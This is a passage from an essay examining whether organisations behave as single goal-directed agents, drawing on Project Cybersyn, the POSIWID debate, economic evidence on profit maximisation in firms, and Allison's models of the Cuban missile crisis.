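The fourth step reverses McCallum's arrangement on the Erie Railroad, where news of a delay went directly to the top. It was supposed to protect the factories' independence. But in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book about the project, the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that in practice the staff alerted the factory, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at the same time. He adds that the figures took so long to pass through the computer that warnings came too late to prevent anything, and that busy managers saw little reason to supply data promptly. The operations room displayed slides that designers had drawn by hand. A simulator of the economy produced some models, but Shalizi found no sign that any decision-maker consulted them.

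The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when truck owners began a national strike intended to bring the economy to a halt. According to the *New Statesman*, 40,000 drivers took part. The government used the network to find out which roads were open, keep track of the trucks it still had and send fuel and materials where they were most needed. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina concludes that it helped the government survive. Shalizi agrees that it bought time, but notes that the strike ended with a political compromise, in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet. People coordinated the response by sending messages that others acted on, without using Cyberstride or any cybernetic principle.

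Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, before Cybersyn was finished, so nobody knows what the complete system would have done. But it could not have replaced Gosplan or a market, because it only reported that something had changed at a factory, and managers and officials had to decide how to respond.

### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Beer is now best known for a maxim, "the purpose of a system is what it does". In *What is cybernetics?* (2002), an address he gave in Spain, he presented it as a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*, quotes a fuller version, in which Beer adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do what it consistently fails to do. Anil Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting by assuming that a system's results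 are precisely what it was designed to produce.

The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim in April 2025 on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that if a cancer hospital cures two-thirds of its patients, its purpose is still to cure as many as it can. Likewise, New York's buses emit carbon dioxide, but their purpose is to carry passengers. In a follow-up, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, he in effect proposed the test of prediction. If the hospital were on course to cure 70% next year, and someone suggested driving a recovered alcoholic doctor back to drink to return the rate to 66%, the managers would reject the suggestion. They would probably adopt a cheap measure that raised the rate. Both responses are predictable if the hospital's purpose is to cure as many patients as possible, but not if it is to cure 66%.

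He offered Iranian intelligence as a counterexample to Beer's fuller version of the maxim. It has repeatedly failed to keep Israeli agents out of the country's nuclear programme. But an observer who assumes that it is trying to do so will expect it to question security staff and intercept Israeli messages, and will predict its behaviour far better than an observer who is not allowed to assume this. This seems decisive against the maxim taken literally, because an organisation can fail at something for years and still be easiest to predict as an agent that is trying to do it.

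Defenders of the maxim usually mean something weaker. The programmer Nelson Elhage (2025) separates two uses. Engineers use it as a reminder to check what a component does rather than what someone intended it to do. In political arguments, people use it to infer that whoever runs a harmful system wants the harm. Elhage considers the first use close to a truism and the second a rule of thumb to weigh against other evidence.

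In *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*, Aashish Reddy defends the maxim that a system's purpose is what it does for cases where bad results come from incentives that the organisation could change. If a civil service says it wants rapid innovation but rewards caution, Reddy would infer its purpose from the caution, because founders, leaders and staff have different goals and it is unclear whose should count. But cancer is hard to cure however doctors are paid, so an observer must first establish whether bad results come from the incentives or from the difficulty of the task, and the maxim adds little once he knows this.

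A commenter, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would give up the bad result if it could get the good one without it, as the hospital would. Alexander liked the test but raised the case of a charity that pays its head a high salary. The board and donors might gladly pay less if the charity could help the poor just as much, but the head would refuse. The charity's choice then depends on who wins, so describing the bargaining among its members is more useful than assigning it a single purpose. He made a similar point about homelessness in San Francisco, where some groups build shelters and others oppose forcing people into them. Treating them all as one system that aims to preserve homelessness hides the fact that each group does roughly what it claims to do.

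Much of the quarrel depends on the meaning of "what it does". Alexander's examples refute the maxim if the phrase covers only past results, but if it also covers how the system would respond to a change, the maxim comes close to Dennett's method of ascribing goals. The chandelier factory, for example, was officially meant to provide lighting, but it produced heavy lamps. If planners had begun to count lamps instead of weighing them, the managers would presumably have switched to small, light ones. The goal of meeting the target predicts both the heavy lamps and the switch, and one could not infer it from either the official purpose or the lamps.

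### Accountability sinks

The economist Dan Davies revived Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), a book about why large organisations so often do things that nobody in them will answer for. He calls one cause an "accountability sink", in which a rule or procedure determines a decision and the employee who carries it out cannot change it. Anyone harmed by the decision can complain only to that employee, so the complaint never reaches anyone who could act on it.

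One of his examples concerns 440 ground squirrels that arrived at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in April 1999 on a KLM flight from Beijing. They lacked import papers, so the airline could not send them on to the buyer in Athens, and nobody arranged to send them back. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered them destroyed, and staff put them all into an industrial shredder. KLM later expressed sincere regret and called the order unethical, but said its employees had been formally correct to obey it.

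Someone at the ministry wrote the policy and someone applied it, and a determined inquiry could have held both responsible. Such rules can be useful, since an official who can't make exceptions can't take bribes for them. But the procedure removed any chance to correct the decision in time, because the staff who could see 440 live animals in front of them had no way to act on what they saw.

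## Whether firms act as if they had one goal: theory and evidence since 1932

An economics textbook would treat KLM as a single decision-maker that wants as much profit as possible. Such a decision-maker would be unlikely to call the same act both formally correct and unethical. Since the 1930s, economists have argued over whether real firms resemble this model and, if they don't, why predictions based on it are often correct.

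### Owners, managers and company law

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means concluded that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside banking, because no shareholder owned enough to overrule them. Those companies held 58% of the group's wealth. The largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad, for example, owned about a third of one per cent of it. Such an owner has little reason to watch the managers, since he would bear the whole cost and receive a tiny part of the gain.

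This extends Adam Smith's complaint about joint-stock companies to much of American industry. It shows that managers could pursue their own ends, but not that they did. In 1983, George Stigler and Claire Friedland examined data from the period and found no sign that firms controlled by managers earned less or paid their executives more.

Company law gives directors a goal, but courts seldom check that they pursue it. Henry Ford wanted to stop paying special dividends and use the money to expand the company and sell cheaper cars. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company* (1919), a Michigan court held that a business corporation exists mainly for its shareholders' profit, and it made the company pay out about $19 million. But it refused to stop the expansion, because judges are not business experts. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, also expect directors to promote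 the company's value for its stockholders, though they don't overturn decisions that directors made honestly, on adequate information and without a personal interest. A director who wants to raise wages can nearly always argue that contented workers will increase profits in the long run.

Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to employees, suppliers and the community. German law lets directors weigh employees' interests alongside those of shareholders, and in companies with more than 2,000 employees the workforce elects half of the supervisory board. An observer can learn from these laws how directors may defend their decisions, but needs other evidence to establish what a firm pursues.

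### Orders in place of prices

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs. A baker who hired help by the day would have to find someone every morning and agree on the work and the wage. It is cheaper to sign one contract under which an employee agrees, within limits, to do what the baker tells him. Coase pointed out that a worker who moves from one department to another usually does so because he is ordered to, not because wages in the two departments changed. In his theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing on the market.

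Coase thus gave economists a reason to treat the firm as a unit, because within it one plan replaces many separate bargains, but he did not show that the plan aims at maximum profit. According to standard theory, a firm that maximises profit raises its output until the last unit adds as much to cost as to revenue. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported interviews with 38 businessmen, most of whom instead worked out the full cost of a unit and added a customary margin. A long controversy followed. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) reports that some historians count the most influential defence of profit maximisation among the last contributions to that controversy.

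### Survival without foresight

That defence came from Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He gave up the assumption that firms maximise profit but argued that economists could keep most of their conclusions, because firms that make money survive and firms that lose it disappear, whatever their owners intend. In his example, which the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023) takes up, many drivers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road it is can predict where the cars will be the next day, although no driver knew. If the stations move, the same person can also predict where the next day's drivers will end up.

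Milton Friedman made the argument famous in 1953. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, he compared firms to an expert billiard player, whose shots one can predict by assuming that he calculates the angles with complicated formulas. One problem is that the analogy assumes expertise. The formulas would not predict a beginner's shots, so Friedman needs a reason to think that firms are experts. He argues that selection makes them so, because firms that happen to act like well-informed maximisers prosper and expand, while the others lose the means to carry on.

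Suppose, for example, that 100 workshops make the same furniture, which sells for $100 a batch. Each founder arbitrarily picked one of four methods and never changes it, and 25 workshops use each method. At first, an hour of labour and an hour of machine time each cost $10. Later, wages rise to $16 and machine time falls to $6.

| Method | Labour hours per batch | Machine hours per batch | Profit at first | Profit after the change |
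|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly by hand | 7 | 2 | $10 | −$24 |
| Some machinery | 5 | 3 | $20 | $2 |
| Much machinery | 3 | 8 | −$10 | $4 |
| Nearly all machinery | 2 | 10 | −$20 | $8 |

At first the 50 workshops with the most machinery lose money and close. The survivors use an average of 6 hours of labour per batch, compared with 4.25 for the original hundred. After wages rise, new founders again pick methods at random, and this time the workshops that do most of the work by hand close. If the other three methods are equally common, the average falls to 3.3 hours. An economist who assumed that the workshops minimise costs would have correctly predicted that the trade would use less labour once wages rose, even though no workshop ever changed its method or compared two costs.

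He would have been wrong about every workshop, because he would have expected each one to respond to the new wage and none did. The goal of low cost therefore predicts how the trade as a whole behaves, but predicting what each workshop does requires a list of its habits. The workshops that work mostly by hand also stayed in business at first on half the profit of the best. This fits Alchian's condition for survival, which is a positive profit and not the highest possible one. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, stress that Alchian thought firms were unable to maximise profit, but that economists could still model them as if they did.

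### Winter's objection

Sidney Winter objected in 1964 that selection produces this result only under conditions that often fail. Firms have to keep their habits, because if every workshop picked a new method at random each year, last year's survivors would do no better than anyone else. Profitable firms also have to grow, but an owner who is content with one workshop may not reinvest his profits. Finally, some firm has to be using the best method already. Without the new founders, the change in wages would have left only workshops with some machinery, because those with more had already closed. The trade would have continued to make a profit of $2 a batch when $8 was possible.

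The last condition matters most for prediction. Economists mainly want to know what firms will do when wages, taxes or technology change, and firms that survived under the old conditions may do badly under the new ones until selection has had time to work again. Tjalling Koopmans argued in 1957 that anyone who believes in profit maximisation because of selection should build a theory of selection instead.

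A firm that pursues something other than profit sometimes earns more than one that aims at profit. Armstrong and Huck's *Behavioral Economics as Applied to Firms* surveys work on the benefits of employing managers who are overconfident or have aims other than profit. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and the first pays its manager according to sales. The second knows that he will produce a lot whatever happens, so it reduces its own output to keep the price from collapsing. The first firm may then earn more than it would have under a manager who cared only about profit.

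### Car dealers and their bonuses

Direct tests of selection are rare, because researchers seldom know which choice would have been most profitable. Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, found a case where they did know. An American car maker let its dealers choose each year between two bonus contracts. In 2017, one cost $40,000 and paid $200 per car to a dealer who just met his monthly target. The other cost $20,000 and paid $150. A dealer who just met the target every month and sold 60 cars a month would have cleared $104,000 for the year with the $40,000 contract and $88,000 with the $20,000 contract. At 20 cars a month, he would have cleared $8,000 with the first and $16,000 with the second. The two contracts were equally profitable at about 33 cars a month.

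The data cover 4,170 dealerships from 2017 to 2019. Dealers who took part in a given year would have done better with the other contract or with none 20% of the time, and each mistake cost them $18,453 on average. Huffman and colleagues judged the choices by the sales that followed, so some mistakes were bad luck, but bad luck can't explain the larger ones. Dealers who lost $50,000 to $60,000 by taking the cheaper contract would typically have had to expect their sales to fall by more than 27% to justify that choice, and sales fell that much in fewer than 5% of cases.

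Competition reduced mistakes. Dealers chose the wrong contract 11.6% of the time in the most competitive markets and 22.9% of the time where one dealer had most of the sales. Alchian and Friedman's explanation implies that careless dealers in competitive markets should have gone out of business. But when Huffman and colleagues left out the 461 dealerships that closed during the period, the effect of competition was almost the same, so it came from dealers who stayed in business and chose better. Three years is a short time for selection to work, and it may still matter over decades. The result fits the single-agent description better than selection would have, because these dealers, unlike the workshops, changed what they did under pressure. However, 17% of choices were mistakes even in the most competitive quarter of cases.

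### Good enough

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that economists should start from how people in firms really decide. He used the term bounded rationality for choice by decision-makers with limited knowledge, attention and computing ability. In a 1955 article he considered someone selling a house. To maximise, the seller would have to know how likely every possible offer was on every future day. Instead he can satisfice, as Simon called it, by setting a price he would be happy with and accepting the first offer that reaches it. He lowers the price if no offer comes near it for some weeks, and raises it if several offers come on the first day.

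One objection is that satisficing is just maximising with the cost of searching included. A seller who stops looking when another week of waiting would cost more than it is likely to bring in has made the best choice available to him. Simon's supporters reply that working out the best moment to stop is harder than the calculation the seller was trying to avoid. The two accounts also make different predictions, because a maximiser's minimum price depends on what he expects from future buyers, while a satisficer's depends on what he has got used to.

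Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to whole companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, who want different things and never fully agree. The sales department wants low prices and large stocks, and the accountants want neither. *Extending the Cyert-March Duopoly Model* lists the four ideas by which the theory explains how such a firm can act:

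- Quasi-resolution of conflict. The firm attends to its goals one at a time. It may cut prices in spring because sales are down and cut stocks in autumn because costs are up, without ever asking whether the two decisions fit together.
- Uncertainty avoidance. Managers prefer quick reactions and industry customs to forecasts.
- Problem-driven search. They look for a better way of doing things only when some target has been missed, and they look near the problem first.
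- Organisational learning. Targets and rules change with experience.

### The department store and the supermarket

To test the theory, Cyert and March studied how one department of a large store set its prices. The buyer's rule for ordinary goods was to divide the cost by 0.6 and move to the nearest price ending in 95 cents, so an item that cost $12 sold for $19.95. Other rules covered sales and markdowns. They wrote these rules as a computer program and tested it on invoices they had not used to write it, counting a prediction as correct only if it matched to the penny. The program correctly predicted 188 of 197 ordinary prices (95%), 56 of 58 sale prices and 140 of 159 markdowns.

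No theory of profit maximisation could have matched this hit rate, and the program contained nothing about what customers would pay. But that does not show that the store failed to maximise profit. If sales of an article fall by 2.5% whenever its price rises by 1%, the most profitable price is its cost times 2.5/1.5, or its cost divided by 0.6. The buyer's rule might have been a habit, or it might have come from an earlier, sound calculation. Telling which would require checking whether the price changes where customers respond differently to price.

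DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2017), in *Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains*, made this comparison with the prices of 1,365 products in 9,415 American food stores. They estimated how sensitive customers were to prices at each store. In economists' terms, the elasticity η is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%, and the most profitable price is

price = cost × η / (1 + η)

In a typical chain, η was about −2.22 at a store whose customers were fairly insensitive to price and −2.81 at one whose customers were fairly sensitive. For a product that costs the store $1, the formula gives a price of $1.82 at the first store and $1.55 at the second, a difference of 17%. The actual prices differed by 0.4%. Charging the most profitable price at each store would have raised the median chain's annual profit by an estimated $16.1 million, or 1.6% of its revenue.

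The formula was much better at predicting price differences between chains. Chains with less price-sensitive customers charged more, by nearly the predicted amount. So the profit goal predicts a chain's general price level quite well but almost nothing about how prices differ among its stores. From discussions with managers and consultants, DellaVigna and Gentzkow suspect that inertia is the main reason chains don't tailor prices to each store, although some chains also feared that customers would resent paying different prices in different places.

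The chains may instead have chosen uniform prices for good reason. RetailWire's *Should uniform pricing be the norm for large chains?* reports a study in which large chains in competitive markets had little to gain from local pricing, because it could start price wars. The formula omits this risk because it takes rivals' prices as given. If the risk is serious, some of the missing $16.1 million was never available to the chains. To judge that a firm falls short of its goal, an observer has to calculate what the goal required, and may get this wrong too.

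### A set of contracts

In a 1976 article, Michael Jensen and William Meckling rejected the question of what goal a firm has. They called the firm a legal fiction through which owners, managers, workers, lenders and customers contract with one another. Nobody treats the wheat market as a person with intentions, they wrote, and it is just as mistaken to treat a firm as one. The behaviour of both results from bargaining among people with different aims.

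This view also let them explain why managers might serve shareholders who do not watch them closely. If an owner runs his own firm and spends $1,000 of the firm's money on a better office carpet, he bears the full $1,000. If he has sold 80% of the shares, he bears only $200 and the other shareholders pay the rest, so he will probably spend more. But people who buy the shares can foresee this and will offer less for them. He can get a higher price by accepting audits and other limits on his conduct. The firm may then look as if it pursued its shareholders' profit, although each person is just keeping to terms that suited him.

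Even if they are right about what a firm consists of, ascribing a goal to it may not be a mistake. A chess computer consists of circuits, but Dennett could predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win. Whether a firm's goal or its contracts better predict its behaviour is an empirical question, and outsiders usually know far more about the likely goal than about the contracts. The comparison with the wheat market also overlooks Coase's point about orders. The head office of a supermarket chain can order its stores to raise prices on Monday, but nobody can give the wheat market such an order. DellaVigna and Gentzkow followed 114 stores that passed from one chain to another. The stores stayed in the same neighbourhoods, but their prices quickly stopped following the old chain's and began to follow the new chain's. Predicting a store's prices therefore requires knowing which chain owns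 it, and a list of the people who work and shop there helps little.

### Electricity bids in Texas

The Texas electricity market lets researchers compare how well different firms pursued profit in the same conditions. Firms there sold most of their power under contracts agreed in advance. For the last 2 to 5%, each of them sent the market's operator a schedule every hour, offering to raise or lower its output by various amounts at various prices. The operator then set the price at which the offers matched the demand. Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, had the bids and the running costs of the firms' plants. They could therefore work out the schedule that would have earned each firm the most on weekday evenings between September 2001 and January 2003. They scored a firm by

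share achieved = (actual profit − profit from not bidding) / (highest possible profit − profit from not bidding)

A firm that bids perfectly scores 100%, and a firm that might as well have stayed away scores zero.

| Firm | Gain from bidding ($ per hour) | Highest possible gain ($ per hour) | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 3,422 | 4,333 | 79% |
| Brownsville | 173 | 343 | 50% |
| TXU | 1,243 | 3,159 | 39% |
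| Central Power and Light | 185 | 2,407 | 8% |
| Guadalupe | 140 | 2,380 | 6% |
| Extex Laporte | −1,230 | 1,497 | −81% |

Reliant and TXU together owned 42% of the state's generating capacity. Most small firms did far worse than these two, although Brownsville, a small city utility, did better than TXU, and Central Power and Light, a fairly large firm, reached only 8%.

Lack of information was not the cause. Every trader could have found out what rivals had bid three days earlier, and Hortaçsu and Puller calculated that bidding as if rivals would repeat those bids would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 for perfect bidding. The small firms typically asked so much for extra power, and offered so little for the chance to cut back, that the operator rarely called on them. The assumption that Guadalupe wanted to avoid being called on would have predicted its bids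 better than the assumption that it wanted money.

The traders whom the researchers interviewed offered an explanation consistent with firms pursuing profit. A good trading desk costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so a small firm may sensibly do without one. This is plausible for Brownsville, which could have gained at most $343 an hour. It is less convincing for Guadalupe, which gave up about $2,240 an hour. Over the roughly 185 weekdays a year without congestion on the power lines, that comes to some $400,000 for a single hour of the day. However, these sales were a small part of each firm's business. On average, the firms earned at most 80% of the total profit available to them, a figure that assumes they did everything right in their contracts. Small firms also improved by about 10% a year.

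### An airline with three departments

The dealers, chains and power companies might have missed profits because somebody was careless or wanted something other than profit. In *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues (2024) describe a large American airline that did not set the most profitable fares even though every department wanted profit. They obtained its bookings, its forecasts and the code of its pricing program. The January 2023 version of the paper covers nearly 300,000 flights on 470 routes.

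One department decides where to fly and with how many seats. The pricing department draws up a menu of possible fares for each route. The revenue management department forecasts how many people will want to fly at each fare. A program then combines these inputs and sets how many seats to sell at each fare. Its code has hardly changed in 25 years. It treats every flight separately, ignores competitors and does not take into account that it will run again the next day. If a flight has plenty of empty seats, it offers the lowest fare on the menu.

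That fare was usually too low. According to the airline's own forecasts, a slightly higher fare would have raised revenue in 98% of cases, despite losing some passengers. The forecasters knew about the problem but could not change the menu or the program. So they inflated their forecasts, by nearly 25% three months before departure and by 8% near the end, because the program holds back cheap seats when the forecast for later demand is high. This reduced the share of flights on which the fare was too low in this sense to 38%. Soviet factory managers also sent false figures to their superiors, but they did it for their bonuses, whereas Hortaçsu and colleagues found no conflict of interest between the airline's departments.

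They then simulated changing one department's behaviour while the others stayed the same. The pricing department gained nothing by removing the low fares on its own, and the forecasters gained nothing by distorting their figures more or less than they already did. Each department head was acting sensibly given what the others did. The airline still fell short of profit, though everybody there aimed at it, whereas the furniture trade moved towards low costs without anybody aiming at them.

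Competition may not correct this quickly. Job advertisements suggest that the other large American airlines divide the work in the same way, as do hotels, cruise lines and car-rental firms, so there are few better-organised rivals to drive the others out. Ignoring competitors may even be profitable when every firm does it. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) models firms that each estimate demand from their own past prices and sales alone and then set the price that looks best. These firms end up charging more than the competitive price. If they also earn more, competition will not drive out firms that make this mistake.

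For the routes where it was feasible, Hortaçsu and colleagues calculated the fares that a single, fully rational decision-maker would have charged. Anyone who assumed that the airline charged these fares would overestimate its revenue by 14%. They would also miss that holidaymakers, who book early, pay more than these fares, while business travellers, who book late, pay less.

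## Whether states act as single agents: the Cuban missile crisis and after

Governments also divide work among departments, but these departments, unlike the airline's, often have different goals. International relations theorists nevertheless usually treat a state as a unitary actor, a single decision-maker with one set of preferences. They have argued most about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island to make the Soviet Union remove them.

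### Why theorists treat the state as one actor

One practical reason to treat a state as a single agent is that outsiders can count its missiles but seldom know who argued for what in its cabinet. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave another reason in 1979, arguing that states must look after their own security, whatever their domestic politics, because no higher authority protects them. Someone can accept either reason without sharing Hobbes's view that the state is a person.

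Nuclear deterrence shows what the assumption can predict. Suppose a state would gain 10 by destroying all of a rival's missiles in a surprise attack, and would lose 100 if any survived to retaliate. Peace counts as 0. If q is the chance of destroying them all, an attack is worthwhile only when

10q > 100(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 91%. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that an equal number of missiles on each side therefore does not guarantee peace. Two states with 500 missiles each in the open may both be tempted to strike first. If each instead hides 50 in submarines, q falls almost to zero and neither has a reason to attack, even if one of them has far more missiles than the other.

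This prediction does not depend on who governs either state, but it assumes that whoever can start a war makes this calculation and can act on it. In 1914 the Russian tsar wanted to mobilise only part of his army, but the army had workable plans only for mobilising all of it. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor even though Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack, had warned that he had no confidence in winning a war that lasted two or three years.

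### Allison's three models

In a 1969 article and a 1971 book, the political scientist Graham Allison compared three ways of explaining what a government does. He asked readers to imagine watching a chess game on a screen without seeing who moves the pieces. Each side might have one player who wants to win, as most people would assume. It might instead have several groups that each move their own pieces by a fixed routine, or several players who bargain over every move.

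Analysts who use the single-agent model look for a goal that would make the government's action the best available choice. Those who use the routine model start from bounded rationality and from Cyert and March's work on firms. They see a government as a collection of organisations with standard procedures. Leaders can choose among these procedures but can't change them quickly. The best prediction of what an organisation will do tomorrow is roughly what it did today. In the bargaining model, officials with different jobs and ambitions compete over each decision, and the result may be something none of them wanted.

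Allison applied all three to the crisis.

| Event | Single agent | Routine | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union sends missiles | It wants to reduce the American lead in long-range missiles | Its forces had planned for war in Europe and had many medium-range missiles | One plan satisfies officials worried about Cuba, Berlin and the cost of weapons |
| Soviet crews leave the sites uncovered | A mistake | Crews build as they do at home | No clear explanation |
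| An American U-2 spy plane photographs the sites only on 14 October | The risk of losing a plane outweighs the likely value of the pictures | Agents' reports arrive slowly, and the CIA and Air Force dispute who should fly | President Kennedy has denied that there are such missiles, so officials hesitate to look |
| The United States chooses a blockade | It shows resolve and leaves the next move to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev | The Air Force won't promise to destroy every missile | Kennedy's closest advisers unite against an air strike |
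| The Navy carries it out | Kennedy gives Khrushchev time to think | The Navy follows its manual | The defence secretary and the head of the Navy quarrel over who is in charge |

### The Soviet missiles

The single-agent model explains the decision to send the missiles fairly well. A few medium-range missiles would have been enough to deter an invasion of Cuba, but the Soviet Union also planned to install intermediate-range missiles, which cost more and were easier to spot. This suggests it wanted more than to protect Cuba. The United States had many more missiles that could reach the Soviet Union than the Soviet Union had that could reach the United States, and bases in Cuba would narrow the gap.

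Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, object that Allison looked for one goal when a rational state can have several. Khrushchev might have wanted to protect Cuba as well as narrow the American lead in nuclear missiles, even if putting missiles in Cuba was not the best way to protect it. Soviet files that Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali used for a 1997 book support this objection, since they show him concerned with both goals. Khrushchev proposed the plan himself and his colleagues approved it despite Anastas Mikoyan's doubts, so bargaining among them adds little to the explanation.

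The uncovered launch sites are harder to explain with the single-agent model. The Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy, then built the sites in plain view and in its usual layout. Allison attributed this to the crews never having needed to hide a site at home. Bendor and Hammond find this interesting but point out that the layout may have had sound engineering reasons. Sergey Radchenko and Vladislav Zubok, who described newly released Soviet military documents in 2023, add another cause. A Soviet marshal had reported after visiting Cuba that palm trees would conceal the missiles, but the trees gave far too little cover. A single agent with that report would have made the same mistake, so the uncovered sites are weaker evidence that the crews were following routine than Allison thought.

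### The reconnaissance flight

On 10 September the committee that directed the U-2s stopped sending them over western Cuba. On 4 October it decided to resume the flights, but the one that found the missiles took place ten days later. Allison attributed the delay largely to a dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over which of them should fly the missions.

In *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, Krasner (1972) attributes only the first five days of the delay to the dispute. An engine reportedly failed during an attempt on 9 October, and bad weather caused the rest of the delay. He also thinks that the committee had good reasons to stop in September. The Soviet Union had just installed anti-aircraft missiles in western Cuba, and China had shot down a U-2 on 9 September. Losing another might have forced the United States to give up the flights altogether, and would have embarrassed a president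 who was telling the public to be patient about Cuba.

Later research mostly supports Krasner. In *Blind over Cuba* (2012), David Barrett and Max Holland used declassified records to show that senior officials, including the secretary of state, had restricted the September flights because they feared an international incident. This is consistent with a single agent weighing risks, but also with officials protecting their president before an election.

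### Choosing the blockade

Kennedy and most of his advisers at first preferred an air strike on the missiles. The Air Force told him that it could not guarantee destroying more than 90% of them. Soviet forces had 24 launchers for medium-range missiles in Cuba, so two or three might have survived. The Air Force proposed about 500 flights because its existing plan also covered airfields and other targets, and its manuals classified the missiles as mobile. In the second week, civilian experts found that moving the missiles would take days.

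Allison saw this as a case of routine removing an option, but Krasner doubts that a better estimate would have changed the decision. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected to a surprise attack that resembled Pearl Harbor, and the president had already learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 not to trust military promises. The president could also order an air strike later if the blockade failed. No one could be sure that the photographs showed every missile, and American intelligence had in fact found only 33 of the 42 that the Soviet Union later took home.

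Kennedy's secret tapes of the meetings complicate the bargaining account, in which his brother opposed the air strike from the start. On the first day, Robert Kennedy asked whether the United States could stage an incident as a pretext for invasion. Some of Allison's evidence came from the memoirs of participants, who had reason to make themselves look moderate. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, an adviser who had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir, admitted removing an explicit reference to a secret deal over American missiles in Turkey.

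### What happened at sea

Allison's most alarming claim was that the Navy had disobeyed the president. Kennedy had reportedly ordered it to move the blockade closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison calculated from the time and place of the Navy's first boarding that its destroyers had stayed on the original line. Joseph Bouchard, a naval officer who studied the Navy's records for *Command in Crisis* (1991), rejected Allison's account.

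Other events do support the routine model. Following their procedures, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface. The Americans learned decades later that these submarines carried nuclear torpedoes. On 27 October, an American U-2 on a routine mission near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. An observer who treated the Soviet Union as a single agent would have taken the shootdown as a deliberate escalation. Kennedy's advisers had agreed in advance to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a U-2 was shot down, but he refused.

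In the second edition of *Essence of Decision* (1999), Allison and Zelikow acknowledge that the tapes and archives show several of the first edition's explanations to be wrong and others insufficient. They kept the three models but rewrote most of the text. Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still doesn't explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved.

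### Do presidents control the bargaining?

Krasner mainly objects to the idea that a president is just one player among many. The president appoints the heads of departments, can dismiss them and decides whose advice he hears. Robert Kennedy's post as attorney general gave him no claim to a say in the crisis, but he was at the centre of it because his brother wanted him there. Krasner also disputes the claim that officials' views depend on the posts they hold. The secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, at first favoured diplomacy, and some of the president's most important advisers had no department to defend.

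Krasner thinks the most important decision in the crisis was to rule out doing nothing or relying on diplomacy alone. Allison argued that Kennedy's political position left him no choice, but Krasner replies that a different president might have chosen otherwise. He adds that voters can't hold leaders responsible for acts they attribute to an uncontrollable bureaucracy.

The tapes largely support Krasner on the choice of policy. On 27 October Kennedy was more willing than most of his advisers to trade the missiles in Turkey for those in Cuba, and he secretly promised to remove the ones in Turkey. But if Krasner is right, an observer could have predicted American policy by studying Kennedy, without ascribing any goal to the state itself. Krasner's argument is therefore stronger against the bargaining model than for treating the state as a single agent. He also concedes that Allison is more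 convincing about how the government carried out its decisions, where even a president who gave the crisis nearly all his time could not control events.

### Are the models clear enough to test?

Bendor and Hammond examine the assumptions in each of Allison's models about the number of actors, whether their goals conflict, how rational they are and how much they know. They find it hard to tell his routine and bargaining models apart, because both seem to involve several imperfectly informed people with limited rationality and conflicting goals. If either model predicts an event correctly, it is unclear which of its assumptions led to the correct prediction.

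They also think Allison made the single-agent model too weak by leaving out uncertainty and what each state expected the other to do. They illustrate this with a game, using invented payoffs, in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba while the Soviet Union decides whether to send missiles.

| | Soviet Union sends missiles | Soviet Union doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| United States inspects closely | US 1, USSR −1 | US −1, USSR 1 |
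| United States inspects casually | US −1, USSR 2 | US 2, USSR 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the United States always inspects closely, the Soviet Union won't send missiles, and close inspection is wasted effort. If the United States then relaxes, the Soviet Union does better by sending them. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random. With these payoffs, the United States inspects closely half the time and the Soviet Union sends missiles 60% of the time, which leaves each side indifferent between its two options. Two rational states could therefore end up with missiles in Cuba while the United States isn't inspecting closely, so a late discovery doesn't by itself show that an organisation failed.

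Their criticism of the routine model is that simple rules can produce complicated behaviour. For example, suppose an office sets each year's figure x by the rule

next x = 3.7 × x × (1 − x)

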